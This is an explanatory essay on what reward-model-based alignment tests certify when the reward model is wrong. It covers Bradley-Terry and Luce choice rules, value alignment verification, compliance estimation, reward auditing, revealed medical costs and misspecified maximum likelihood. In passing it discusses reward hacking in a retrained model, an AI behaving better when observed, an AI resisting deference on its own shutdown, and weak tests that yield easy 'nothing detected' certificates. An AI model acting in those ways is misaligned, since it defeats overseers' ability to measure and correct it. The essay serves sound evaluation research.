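# What alignment tests certify when the assumed reward model is wrong

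## Alignment tests that rest on a reward model

An alignment test is a procedure for deciding whether an AI system does what people want. The tester needs some account of what people want, and a common source is a reward model, a function that scores outcomes or answers by how much people want them. The tester either assumes this function or fits it to data, then compares the AI system with it and gives a verdict of "aligned" or "misaligned". When the reward model is wrong, the test still yields a verdict, but it is hard to say what the tester can conclude from it. Econometricians, who estimate models of human behaviour from data, have worked for decades on the general problem of drawing conclusions from a wrong model. The literature on alignment tests is young and small, and most of the relevant theory comes from econometrics or from research on reward learning.

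### Rewards, policies and choice rules

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Lambert (2026) illustrates it with a thermostat in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The state is the room temperature, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. A thermostat's designer can write the reward down, but nobody can do that for a good answer to a medical question, so developers of language models learn a reward from comparisons. People pick one of two answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains a reward model to score the picked answer higher. The whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

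Getting from picks to scores takes a choice rule, an assumed link from rewards to observed choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Each option $i$ has a positive weight $p_i$, and the probability that a person prefers $i$ to $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

If the weight is the exponential of a reward, $p_i = e^{r_i}$, the same formula becomes

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}},$$

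which is the logistic rule: the log-odds of preferring $i$ to $j$ equal the difference of their rewards. Only differences matter, as Lambert points out. Adding 5 to every reward changes no probability.

The Luce rule extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to menus of any size. A person chooses option $i$ with probability equal to its weight $p_i$ divided by the sum of the weights of all options on the menu. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), the 2017 paper that launched RLHF justified its use of Bradley-Terry as a special case of this rule from psychology.

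Suppose a chatbot could respond to a question about a drug dose with a full answer, a short answer or a refusal, with weights 6, 3 and 1. In pairs, people prefer the full answer to the short one with probability 6/9, and the short answer to the refusal with probability 3/4. When all three are available, they choose the full answer 60% of the time, the short one 30% and the refusal 10%. The odds of full against short are two to one whether or not the refusal is available. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is the property that the relative odds of two options do not depend on which other options are available.

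Real choices often violate the Luce rule. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) gives the example of three messages, "dog", "cat" and "feline". Suppose half of people choose "dog" over "cat", and "feline" is exactly as popular as "cat". Under the Luce rule, adding "feline" to the options cuts the share of "dog" from a half to a third. But someone who wanted "dog" has no reason to switch because a synonym for "cat" was added.

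In practice the tester has to estimate the weights, usually by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed choices most probable. If the full answer beat the short one in 70 of 100 comparisons, the likelihood of those choices is $q^{70}(1-q)^{30}$, where $q$ is the modelled probability that full beats short. This peaks at $q = 0.7$, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.85. The same principle applies to fitting a neural network instead of two numbers, but the computation is far larger.

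### From choices to a verdict

A reward-based alignment test has four steps. First, the tester collects people's choices over some test design, meaning a distribution of questions, pairs or situations. Second, the tester fits a reward to those choices, or simply assumes one. Third, the tester uses the reward to score the AI system's behaviour, or measures how closely the system's preferences match the ranking that the reward implies. Finally, the tester applies a threshold to the result to reach a verdict.

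Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, make the standard exact. Given a human reward function $R$, a policy $\pi$ is $\epsilon$-value aligned if

$$V_R^*(s) - V_R^{\pi}(s) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

$V_R^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected total reward from following the policy $\pi$ from state $s$, with later rewards discounted, and $V_R^*(s)$ is the same quantity for the best possible policy. So $\epsilon$ is the largest shortfall that the tester will tolerate. The definition takes $R$ to be what the human really wants. A tester who has only a fitted reward $\hat{R}$ can check the inequality with $\hat{R}$ in place of $R$, but the inequality can hold for one reward and fail for the other.

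*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a behavioural alignment test as a finite procedure whose outcome depends only on observable behaviour, and notes that such a test gives no information about behaviour outside the domain it covers. This limit would remain even if the reward model were perfect.

### Two ways to certify

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim that the tester keeps unless the data would be very improbable under it. The size of the test is the highest probability of rejecting a true null. Its power is the probability of rejecting a false null, which depends on how far the null is from the truth and on the amount of data. Testers fix the size in advance, often at 5%, and then need more data to raise the power.

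The choice of null hypothesis matters a great deal for a certificate. One option is to assume that the system is aligned and certify it unless there is evidence against that. The other is to assume a shortfall of at least $\epsilon$ and certify only if the data rule it out.

| Certificate | Null hypothesis | A false certificate is | Its probability depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Misalignment was not detected" | The system is aligned | a missed detection | power |
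| "Misalignment larger than $\epsilon$ was rejected" | The shortfall is $\epsilon$ or more | a false rejection | size |

A certificate of non-detection is easier to get with a less thorough test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this effect for safety benchmarks in which a tester sends a model adversarial prompts and counts the harmful outputs. If the true harm rate is 1%, the tester needs 299 prompts to bring the probability of finding no harmful outputs below 5%. If the rate is 0.1%, a benchmark of 520 prompts, the size of the public set AdvBench, finds none about 59% of the time. The developer could then truthfully report that the test had found nothing.

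*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reverses the hypotheses. Its null is that a language model's failure rate is at or above a tolerance, and the tester certifies the model by rejecting that null. The size of the test then caps the probability of a false certificate, and a small sample hurts the developer instead of the public, because good models fail to get certified. The two forms of test can give the same result. Finding no harmful responses on 299 prompts also rejects "the harm rate is 1% or more" at the 5% level, so the forms differ in whether the tester has declared a margin and collected enough data to reject a harm rate at or above it.

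Showing that two models are equivalent within a small margin takes many test items. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) calculates how many are needed to compare a compressed model with its original. On the MMLU benchmark, at typical rates of disagreement between the two models, certifying that their accuracies lie within two percentage points of each other takes 2,164 items for 80% power. A one-point margin takes 8,656. These numbers are minimums because they assume that the true difference is zero. None of the 16 published equivalence claims that Singh audited stated a numerical margin in advance.

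Pesticide regulators have already faced this problem. *Equivalence testing in pesticide risk assessment* (2026) describes how a failure to detect harm to honeybees in field studies was often taken as evidence of safety, under a 2010 international guideline that required only four colonies per site. The European Food Safety Authority's revised 2023 guidance reverses the burden of proof by counting a pesticide as low risk only if the study shows that the loss in colony size is significantly smaller than 10%.

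The second form is the better one, I would have thought uncontroversially, but its guarantee is only as good as the measurement underneath.

Feng and colleagues correct for an AI judge's mistakes by checking it against a small set of human labels, which they treat as the truth. A reward-based test uses the fitted reward as the truth instead, so a size of 5% means a 5% chance of certifying a system that falls short by the fitted reward. If a system does well by the fitted reward but badly by what people want, the test will certify it with a probability equal to the test's power, and more data will make that false certification more likely.

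### Where a wrong assumption enters

One way a reward model can be wrong is in its form. Brown and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, $R(s) = \mathbf{w}^T\phi(s)$. They argue correctly that linearity restricts the reward little, since the features can be arbitrarily complicated functions, but the features still have to include whatever people care about. If a tester scores medical answers on accuracy and politeness and has no feature for whether the answer warns of an overdose, no choice of weights will make the reward account for the warning.

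The choice rule can also be wrong, as with "dog", "cat" and "feline". *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because a different attribute decides each comparison. No scores for the three options can produce that pattern under Bradley-Terry.

Another assumption is that everyone shares one set of preferences. If the full answer wins 70% of comparisons, a single shared reward implies that each person would pick it seven times in ten. But the result would also be 70% if seven people in ten always wanted the full answer and the other three never did. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) lists the difficulty of representing diverse values with a single reward among the known limitations of RLHF.

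### Misspecification, sampling error and non-identification

Economists use dynamic discrete choice models to infer preferences from sequences of choices, and machine learning researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to infer rewards from behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two methods share a framework and a logistic choice rule. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that they are the same model under matching normalisations. Econometric results about wrong models therefore also apply to rewards that a tester infers from behaviour.

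A model is misspecified when no parameter value makes it match how the data arise or what they are taken to measure. In the earlier example of three answers, this would happen if full beat short, short beat refusal and full beat refusal, each in exactly 70% of comparisons. No set of rewards can produce all three figures, because under Bradley-Terry the first two imply that full should beat refusal 84% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons on each pair, maximum likelihood gives 64%, 64% and 76% instead, and more comparisons would not change these figures. The rewards that produce them are the model's pseudo-true values, which are the values an estimate converges to when the model is wrong.

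Sampling error shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. With 100 comparisons, an observed share of 70% will typically miss the true share by four or five percentage points, and with 10,000 by about half a point. Kaido's *Discussion*, a commentary on misspecification in econometrics, emphasises that the bias from a wrong model does not shrink this way. A confidence interval can therefore be narrow but centred on the wrong number.

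Non-identification means that several rewards fit the data equally well. It can arise even when the model is correct, and more data of the same kind will not resolve it. Sometimes it is harmless, as when one adds the same constant to every Bradley-Terry reward. It can matter more in sequential problems. Rawat and Rust describe families of rewards that imply identical behaviour in one environment but different behaviour once the environment changes.

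Researchers usually choose among rewards that explain the behaviour equally well by adding an assumption, for example that they know the reward of one particular action in every state. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is false, the model can fit the observed behaviour perfectly while the estimated rewards are wrong. Kaido distinguishes statistical misspecification, a mismatch between the model and the distribution of observable data, from econometric misspecification, a failure of the underlying assumptions. A tester who assumes the wrong reward for that action can have a model with econometric misspecification but no statistical misspecification.

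## Four tests and the assumptions behind their verdicts

Four published methods cover most of the ways a tester can use a reward model to judge an AI system. Only the oldest, Value Alignment Verification, ends in a pass or a fail. The other three estimate a quantity, such as how far a system defers to its user, so a tester who wants a verdict has to add a threshold. Each method needs a different set of assumptions to draw a conclusion from the system's choices.

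### A driver's test for robots

Brown and colleagues wanted a "driver's test", a short set of questions that robots of any design can take. The standard is $\epsilon$-alignment, where $\epsilon$ is the largest tolerated shortfall. The tester looks for the smallest set of questions that limits both the rate at which misaligned robots pass (false certificates) and the rate at which aligned robots fail (false alarms). Misalignment is the null hypothesis, so a robot counts as misaligned until it passes. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) still cites this work as the formal treatment of checking alignment with few queries.

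The main theorem covers the strictest case, in which $\epsilon$ is zero and no misaligned robot may pass. It assumes that the robot is rational, meaning that it only takes actions that are optimal under some reward of its own. It also assumes that the robot's reward and the human's are weighted sums of the same features, $\mathbf{w}'^T\phi(s)$ for the robot and $\mathbf{w}^T\phi(s)$ for the human. The robot is then aligned if every policy optimal under its reward is also optimal under the human's.

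Because rewards are weighted sums, values are too. Let $\Phi^{(s,a)}$ be the total amount of each feature, with later amounts discounted, that the human's best policy would expect to collect after action $a$ in state $s$. The value of that action to the human is $\mathbf{w}^T\Phi^{(s,a)}$. For each state, the tester pairs an action $a$ that is best for the human with an action $b$ that is not, and writes the difference $\Phi^{(s,a)} - \Phi^{(s,b)}$ as one row of a matrix $\mathbf{\Delta}$. The robot passes if

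$$\mathbf{\Delta}\mathbf{w}' > 0,$$

which means that every row multiplied by the robot's weights gives a positive number. The weights that pass form the aligned reward polytope, a region with flat faces, each of which comes from a row.

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by crossing one square of water or by walking round over two extra squares of land, and ignore discounting. The human's reward is −1 for each square of land and −50 for each square of water, so walking round is better. The row is then +2 for land and −1 for water. The human's own weights give −2 + 50 = 48. A robot with weights of −1 and −5 gets −2 + 5 = 3 and passes. Its weights are far from the human's, but it would also walk round. A robot with weights of −1 and −1 gets −2 + 1 = −1 and fails.

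The inequality is strict to exclude indifferent robots. A robot whose weights are all zero can rationally do anything, including walk into the water. The strictness also causes occasional false alarms. If the human likes two routes equally, a robot that ranks one of them best and the other worst will always act well, but it fails a row of the test. With the right model, the test never certifies a misaligned robot, though it can reject an aligned one.

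A tester who cannot read the robot's weights can solve for them from the robot's reward in at most $k$ suitably chosen states, where $k$ is the number of features. The tester can also verify the robot by asking which of two trajectories it prefers. In one small gridworld, two such questions were enough to verify any robot. No finite number of observed actions can verify a black-box robot, because a robot that moves at random could pick a correct action every time. For this case, Brown and colleagues offer three heuristics that pick informative states to test, but each can pass a misaligned robot. People who test language models are usually in this position, since they see outputs and not weights on known features.

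The main experiment with inferred human values used a simulated driving task. A synthetic human with a hidden reward answered up to 100 questions about which of two trajectories was better. A program turned the answers into a test, which was used to classify a set of candidate rewards, about half of them aligned. The best tests classified every candidate correctly, and one needed only six of the 100 questions. Accuracy hardly improved beyond 50 questions.

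That is good evidence that short tests can work when the model is right, but it shows nothing about what happens when the model is wrong, because the synthetic human and the candidates were built with the same features. The correct labels also depended on the model, since a candidate counted as aligned if it agreed with the hidden reward on all the relevant questions from a pool of more than 1,000.

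Brown and colleagues also ran a pilot with real preferences, which were their own. Accuracy peaked at 72%, on a set of candidates chosen so that guessing would get about half right. The researchers also decided which candidates were truly aligned, by looking at the best trajectory under each reward and judging whether it seemed reasonable. They call this procedure "unjustified" in their appendix, because a reward can produce a sensible drive and still be wrong in situations that a sensible drive never reaches. The 72% therefore reflects both errors of the test and errors in the labels, and it is unclear how much of the drop from 100% comes from real people not fitting the model.

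Brown and colleagues call the shared linear features "the biggest assumption we make". Complicated features do not help if one is missing, so the paper offers two further defences. The first is that some robots can detect when their features do not explain what a person wants and can ask for more input, though this works only if the missing feature affects what the person does. The second is that a test built on approximate features may still be useful.

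One of the paper's lemmas shows how accurate an approximation is sufficient. If two rewards differ by at most $\epsilon(1-\gamma)/2$ in every state, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, then a policy that is optimal under one loses at most $\epsilon$ under the other, in any environment. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a tolerance of 1, the bound requires the rewards to agree to within 0.005 everywhere. This worst-case bound is often far too strict, but a tester who relies on it needs a very accurate reward.

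### Alignment and compliance

An assistant that shops for someone may choose well because it has the same tastes as its user or because it does what the user wants regardless of its own. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, proposes a way to tell these apart from choices alone. Alignment is the similarity between the AI's preferences and the human's. Compliance is the probability $\alpha$ that the AI sets its own preferences aside and follows the human's. In the Luce Alignment Model, the AI chooses option $x$ from a menu $S$ with probability

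$$A_S(x) = \alpha\,\frac{u(x)}{u(S)} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{v(x)}{v(S)},$$

where $u$ holds the human's weights, $v$ holds the AI's own, and $u(S)$ and $v(S)$ are their totals over the menu. Both parts are Luce rules.

A perfectly aligned AI and a perfectly compliant one make exactly the same choices as the user. If compliance falls, the user loses nothing when the AI shares their preferences, but an AI with opposite preferences could do a lot of damage after a small fall.

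The method relies on violations of IIA. Each Luce rule keeps the odds between two options fixed when the menu changes, but a mixture of two different Luce rules generally does not. Removing an option frees more probability in the rule that assigned it more, which changes how much each rule contributes to the choice between the remaining options. Suleymanov proves that the AI's choices satisfy IIA only if $\alpha$ is 0 or 1 or the two sets of preferences are the same.

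To measure a violation, take two options $x$ and $y$ that both appear on menus $S$ and $T$, and compute

$$D = A_S(x)\,A_T(y) - A_S(y)\,A_T(x).$$

This is zero when the odds of $x$ against $y$ are the same on both menus. Next, write $H_S(x)$ for the probability that the human chooses $x$ from $S$, and compute a similar quantity that crosses the AI's choices with the human's:

$$C = \big[A_S(x)\,H_T(y) - A_S(y)\,H_T(x)\big] + \big[H_S(x)\,A_T(y) - H_S(y)\,A_T(x)\big].$$

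Compliance is the ratio $\alpha = D/C$. Substituting the mixture into $D$ and $C$ eliminates the terms that involve only one Luce rule, because a Luce rule never violates IIA. This leaves $D = \alpha(1-\alpha)K$ and $C = (1-\alpha)K$, where $K$ is the crossed quantity for the human's rule and the AI's own rule.

Suleymanov gives an example with three options. The first two rows below are observed, and the third is what the method recovers.

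| Choice probabilities | $x$ from all three | $y$ from all three | $z$ from all three | $x$ from $\{x,y\}$ | $y$ from $\{x,y\}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI acting for the human | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 7/15 | 8/15 |
| Human | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| AI's own rule | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The AI looks impartial when all three options are available, but it leans slightly towards $y$ when $z$ is removed. That gives $D = 1/45$ and $C = 2/45$, so compliance is 1/2. Subtracting the human's half from the AI's observed choices leaves the AI's own rule. With the weight of $x$ set to 1, the human's weights are $u = (1, 2/3, 1/3)$ and the AI's are $v = (1, 2, 3)$, so the AI ranks the options in the opposite order from the human, even though it seemed to have no preferences.

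The calculation treats the choice probabilities as known, but in practice an analyst would have to estimate them. The violation in the example is small. The AI chooses $x$ over $y$ 46.7% of the time, instead of the 50% that IIA implies. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting a shift of that size with 80% power takes about 4,400 choices from each of the two menus. An analyst could collect that many from a chatbot, but not from the person it serves. Suleymanov offers only theory, with no test on a real AI.

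In what Suleymanov calls the laboratory setting, the analyst observes the choices of both the human and the AI. If the two sets of choices differ at all, the data determine $\alpha$, $u$ and $v$, apart from the arbitrary scale of the weights. If they are identical, the data determine only $u$. The natural null hypothesis for a test here is that the AI chooses as the human does. An AI that passes could be fully aligned, or it could be fully compliant whatever its own preferences are.

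In the field setting, the analyst sees only the AI's choices. If there are at least four options and the choices violate IIA, the analyst can still recover both sets of weights, outside exceptional cases. The analyst solves a cubic equation for each option, which usually gives the two true weights and one spurious value. The spurious value can be discarded because it implies a compliance level inconsistent with the other options. In an example with $\alpha = 3/4$, one option yields the candidates 2, 4/5 and 263/196, and only the first two are consistent with the other options.

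From field data, however, the analyst can measure how far apart the two sets of weights are but cannot tell which set is the user's. Swapping $u$ with $v$ and $\alpha$ with $1-\alpha$ leaves every choice probability unchanged, so compliance of 90% looks the same as compliance of 10%. Suleymanov suggests comparing compliance in the laboratory with compliance in the field to detect an AI that behaves better under observation. This would work if the analyst already knew the user's weights, for instance from the laboratory, and could use them to identify the user's set in the field data.

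Laboratory data fit the model exactly when they satisfy five axioms. First, every available option has a positive probability. Second, the human satisfies IIA. Third, the ratio $D/C$ is the same for all options and menus. Fourth, $D$ has the same sign as $C$ and is smaller in size, which keeps compliance between 0 and 1. Fifth, the AI never chooses an option so rarely that its own rule would need a probability of zero or less. Data can violate these axioms, so an analyst can find out that the model is wrong, which is an advantage over the other three methods.

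The verdict assumes that the human and the AI both follow the Luce rule, and that the AI complies to the same degree on every menu. Suleymanov considers the Luce assumption harmless for the human in the laboratory, since the researcher can construct a synthetic human who satisfies it. The result then describes how the AI treats that synthetic human. Real people who choose among "dog", "cat" and "feline" violate IIA even without an AI's influence, and an AI that copied them perfectly would too. Constant compliance seems to me the more doubtful assumption, because an AI might well defer to its user on groceries but not on whether to shut it down.

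### Auditing what a language model learned

The methods so far compare an AI with a human. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates what reward a language model learned in training, and how sure an auditor can be of that estimate. Someone still has to decide whether that reward is what people want.

Their main experiment uses a base model and a copy that RLHF has made less toxic. The training reward was a toxicity classifier's score, so the researchers know the true reward. Both models complete the same prompts with about 20 tokens each, and the auditor treats the detoxified model's completion as preferred. The auditor assumes that the reward has the form $\theta^T\phi(o)$, where $\phi(o)$ is a fixed list of numbers that the language model computes from the completion $o$. The auditor then uses the Bradley-Terry model to relate rewards to preferences.

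The audit has three stages:

1. The auditor starts with a normal distribution over the weights $\theta$ and updates it on the data. The result is a posterior, a distribution that shows which weights remain plausible. A wide posterior means that many different rewards would explain the behaviour.
2. The auditor feeds in the data in five rounds and checks that the posterior narrows, then looks for completions on which the reward is especially uncertain.
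3. As an optional last step, the auditor retrains the base model with the average inferred reward and compares the result with training on the true reward. The audit succeeds if the two runs look alike. There is no null hypothesis and no numerical margin.

The inferred reward picked the detoxified completion in 75.2% of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B and 77.3% for the larger Llama-3.1-8B. On a second task, helpfulness, the figures were 72.5% and 72.9%. Bou and colleagues measure the posterior's width by the log-determinant of its covariance matrix, which falls as the posterior shrinks. For the smaller model, it was −196 after one round of inference and −897 after the five-round procedure, while accuracy barely changed (76.0% and 75.2%).

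Bou and colleagues read this contraction as evidence that the audit is resolving ambiguity, and they propose that an expansion would flag conflicting data or a misspecified reward. The second idea does not work with their model. When the fit has converged, and taking the scale of the logistic rule as 1, the variance of each weight after a round satisfies

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{old}}^2} + \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]\,d_i^2,$$

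where $p_i$ is the modelled probability of the preference in pair $i$ and $d_i$ is the difference between the two completions on that feature. No term in the sum can be negative, so the variance cannot grow, however badly the data contradict each other. An expansion would mean that the optimisation had not finished. Steady contraction is what the formula guarantees, whether or not the reward has the right form.

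A similar doubt applies to the finding that the reward's variance rises with a completion's distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. In a linear model, this variance is a weighted sum of squared features, which grows with distance almost automatically. The variance is still useful for spotting unusual inputs. When the researchers planted irrelevant keywords in prompts, it separated the marked cases from the clean ones with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The toxicity score alone had an AUC below 0.6.

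The third stage gives the best evidence. A model retrained with the reward from the first round learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". This is reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what the reward was for. With the rewards from later rounds, toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward, and the text stayed fluent. The first round shows that a reward can fail this check. But the check compares the retrained model with one trained on the true reward, which an auditor of a real system would not have. The auditor could still retrain a model and see whether it behaves sensibly.

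If the assumed model is right, a successful audit means the auditor has found the reward behind the change in behaviour. The verdict depends on the frozen features being rich enough to express that reward. Bou and colleagues acknowledge this limit, as well as their use of a classifier as the ground truth. The verdict also depends on treating each detoxified completion as a preference, so any other difference between the two models' completions, such as length or style, would also affect the inferred reward.

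### The costs implied by medical decisions

Doctors deciding whether to diagnose a disease have to weigh a missed case against a false alarm. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, estimate how language models make this trade-off. They presented GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout with patients from four settings: structural heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. For each patient, they asked the model for the probability that the condition was present. They asked in a separate prompt whether the model could make a decision, and what it would decide if it had to. If the model said it could not make a decision, they counted that as a deferral.

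The probability is necessary because a choice alone is ambiguous. A model that diagnoses diabetes in a patient with a 20% risk may weigh missed cases heavily, or it may estimate the risk at 60%. Given the stated probability $p$, Yamin and colleagues assume that a positive diagnosis has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$, a negative one $p\,c_{FN}$, and a deferral $c_{\text{defer}}$. They also assume that choices follow a multinomial logit, which is the Luce rule with each option weighted by the exponential of its negative expected cost. They then estimate the three costs by maximum likelihood.

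Suppose a false positive has a loss of 1, a false negative 4 and a deferral 0.5, and the patient's risk is 30%. The expected losses are 0.7 for a positive diagnosis, 1.2 for a negative one and 0.5 for a deferral. The model would defer 43% of the time, diagnose the disease 35% of the time and rule it out 21% of the time. If all three losses were ten times higher, it would defer 88% of the time. The overall scale reflects how consistently the model picks the option with the lowest expected loss, and we cannot tell large losses from low noise using the data. Only ratios, such as the loss from a false negative relative to a false positive, describe a preference.

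To see how well the costs describe behaviour, the researchers counted how often each model took the action with the lowest expected cost.

| Model | With costs the model stated | With costs fitted to its choices | With fitted costs, when the prompt included its own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
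| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the models are fairly coherent but cannot describe their own objectives. However, several models deferred almost every time in some settings. Assuming a near-zero cost of deferral easily reproduces that behaviour, so a high score can reflect repetition of the same choice as well as coherence. The researchers also asked the models what the relative costs *should* be. A model could answer that sincerely and still decide by other costs, as a person might. The mismatch between stated costs and decisions is a good reason not to rely on a model's stated costs, but it is weaker evidence that the model cannot report the costs it uses.

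The researchers also told the models which costs to use. The fitted ratios usually moved in the right direction, though some moved too little, some too far and a minority the wrong way. The improvement expected from a perfect switch to the new costs had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvement. The correlation rose to 0.91 when the researchers instead used costs re-estimated after the prompt, so the cost model describes this kind of change well.

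If a model's beliefs and costs are separate, giving it a more accurate probability should improve its decisions without changing its costs. The gains predicted on that basis had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual gains. Allowing the costs to change as well raised the correlation to 0.75. Including a probability in the prompt made the models act as if the cost of deferring had risen relative to the cost of mistakes. This is a problem for testers because the "preference" they measure depends on whether the prompt contains a number unrelated to preferences.

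A tester could turn the method into an alignment test by taking as the null hypothesis that the model's cost ratio differs from the user's by more than some margin. If the assumptions hold, a pass would mean that the model trades off errors roughly as the user wants on patients and prompts like these. The most important assumption is that the stated probabilities are the beliefs the model acts on. Yamin and colleagues checked this in several ways. Random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% changed the typical fitted ratio by at most 2.5%, and averaging five answers changed it by less than 2%. These checks address random error, but a model that always overstated risk would do so in all five answers, and this would bias the fitted costs.

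Side by side, the four methods assume the following.

| Method | Form of the reward | How choices follow from it | What else has to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Alignment Verification | Weighted sum of features that human and robot share | The robot always takes a best action by its own reward | The tester's reward is what the human really wants |
| Luce Alignment Model | One positive weight per option, for the human and for the AI | Luce rule for each, mixed | Compliance is the same on every menu |
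| Alignment Auditor | Weighted sum of frozen text features | Bradley-Terry model | The trained model's completion is the preferred one |
| Implied costs | Three costs: false positive, false negative, deferral | Multinomial logit on expected costs | The model acts on the probabilities it states |

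## The quantity a test converges to when the reward has the wrong form

Value Alignment Verification and the Alignment Auditor both assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. A tester can pick the right feature and still be wrong about how the reward depends on it. For example, people often want a moderate amount of something, but with a single weight, more of it is always better or always worse.

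Suppose a medical chatbot can vary the amount of caution in an answer from 0 (no warnings) to 2 (a warning in every sentence). People's reward for an amount $x$ is $2x - x^2$, which peaks at $x = 1$.

| Caution $x$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's reward | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

The tester assumes a reward of $\theta x$ and estimates the weight $\theta$ from pairwise comparisons. Suppose the form of the reward is the only mistake, so people all share the same reward and choose by the logistic rule. Then no value of $\theta$ makes the model correct, and the tester bases the verdict on a pseudo-true value.

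### The closest wrong model

White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, asked where maximum likelihood ends up when the model is false, and credited Berk and Huber with raising the question independently in the 1960s. The answer uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a modelled distribution is from the true one. For a choice between two options, with true probability $p$ and modelled probability $q$, it is

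$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The divergence is zero if $q = p$ and positive otherwise. It is the average log-likelihood lost per choice by using $q$ instead of $p$. The order of the arguments matters, so the divergence is not an ordinary distance. For example, $D(0.5\,\|\,0.9)$ is 0.51, but $D(0.9\,\|\,0.5)$ is 0.37.

Stanford's *Lecture 16 — MLE under model misspecification* (2016) derives the general result, and the same steps work for the Bradley-Terry model. Let $\rho_k$ be the probability that the test presents pair $k$, $d_k$ how much more caution the first answer contains than the second, and $p_k$ the true probability that people prefer the first. The model's estimate of $p_k$ is $\sigma(\theta d_k)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function.

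The tester chooses the $\theta$ that maximises the average log-likelihood of the observed choices. By the law of large numbers, this average approaches its expected value,

$$L(\theta) = \sum_k \rho_k\Big[p_k\log\sigma(\theta d_k) + (1-p_k)\log\big(1-\sigma(\theta d_k)\big)\Big].$$

This is the population objective, the function that a tester with unlimited data would maximise. Adding and subtracting the same expression with the true probabilities in place of the modelled ones gives

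$$L(\theta) = \sum_k \rho_k\big[p_k\log p_k + (1-p_k)\log(1-p_k)\big] - \sum_k \rho_k\, D\big(p_k\,\|\,\sigma(\theta d_k)\big).$$

The first sum does not contain $\theta$, so maximising the likelihood means minimising the average divergence from the true choice probabilities. The estimate converges to the minimiser, called the pseudo-true value $\theta^*$, as long as the minimum is unique and some technical conditions hold. Statisticians call the model's distribution at $\theta^*$ the KL projection of the truth onto the model.

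Setting the derivative of $L$ to zero gives the first-order condition:

$$\sum_k \rho_k\, d_k\,\big(p_k - \sigma(\theta^* d_k)\big) = 0.$$

The fitted model can be wrong about every pair, but its errors must sum to zero when each is multiplied by the pair's difference in caution. So the model gets one quantity exactly right, which is how much more cautious the preferred answer is than the rejected one on average. When every option has its own free reward, each option's predicted total of wins must match its actual total. In the earlier example with three preferences of 70%, the full answer's fitted probabilities of 64% and 76% add up to 140%, as the real ones do.

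### Three test designs

Suppose first that the tester draws pairs evenly from answers with caution 0, 0.5 and 1. People prefer 0.5 to 0 with probability $\sigma(0.75) = 0.679$, prefer 1 to 0.5 with probability $\sigma(0.25) = 0.562$, and prefer 1 to 0 with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.731$. The differences in caution are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so the first-order condition becomes

$$\sigma(\theta^*/2) + \sigma(\theta^*) = 0.5(0.679) + 0.5(0.562) + 0.731 = 1.352.$$

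At $\theta^* = 1$ the left side is 1.354, which is slightly too high. The solution is 0.994.

If the tester uses the levels 1, 1.5 and 2 instead, every preference reverses and the limit is −0.994. All five levels together give ten pairs. For each pair in which people prefer the more cautious answer, there is a mirror-image pair with the same gap in which they prefer the less cautious one, so the terms cancel at $\theta^* = 0$.

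| Caution levels tested | Limit of the weight | What the tester would infer | Average divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1 | +0.99 | People want more caution | 0.005 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | −0.99 | People want less caution | 0.005 |
| 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 | 0 | People do not care | 0.050 |

The three rows describe the same people and differ only in the test design. Any score that the tester calculates from the fitted weight, such as an AI system's shortfall in reward, also converges to its value under the pseudo-true reward.

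The two narrow designs fit fairly well. In the first, the model's probabilities are 62%, 62% and 73%, and the true values are 68%, 56% and 73%. The design with all five levels fits ten times worse, and it leads the tester to conclude that people are indifferent to something they care about a great deal.

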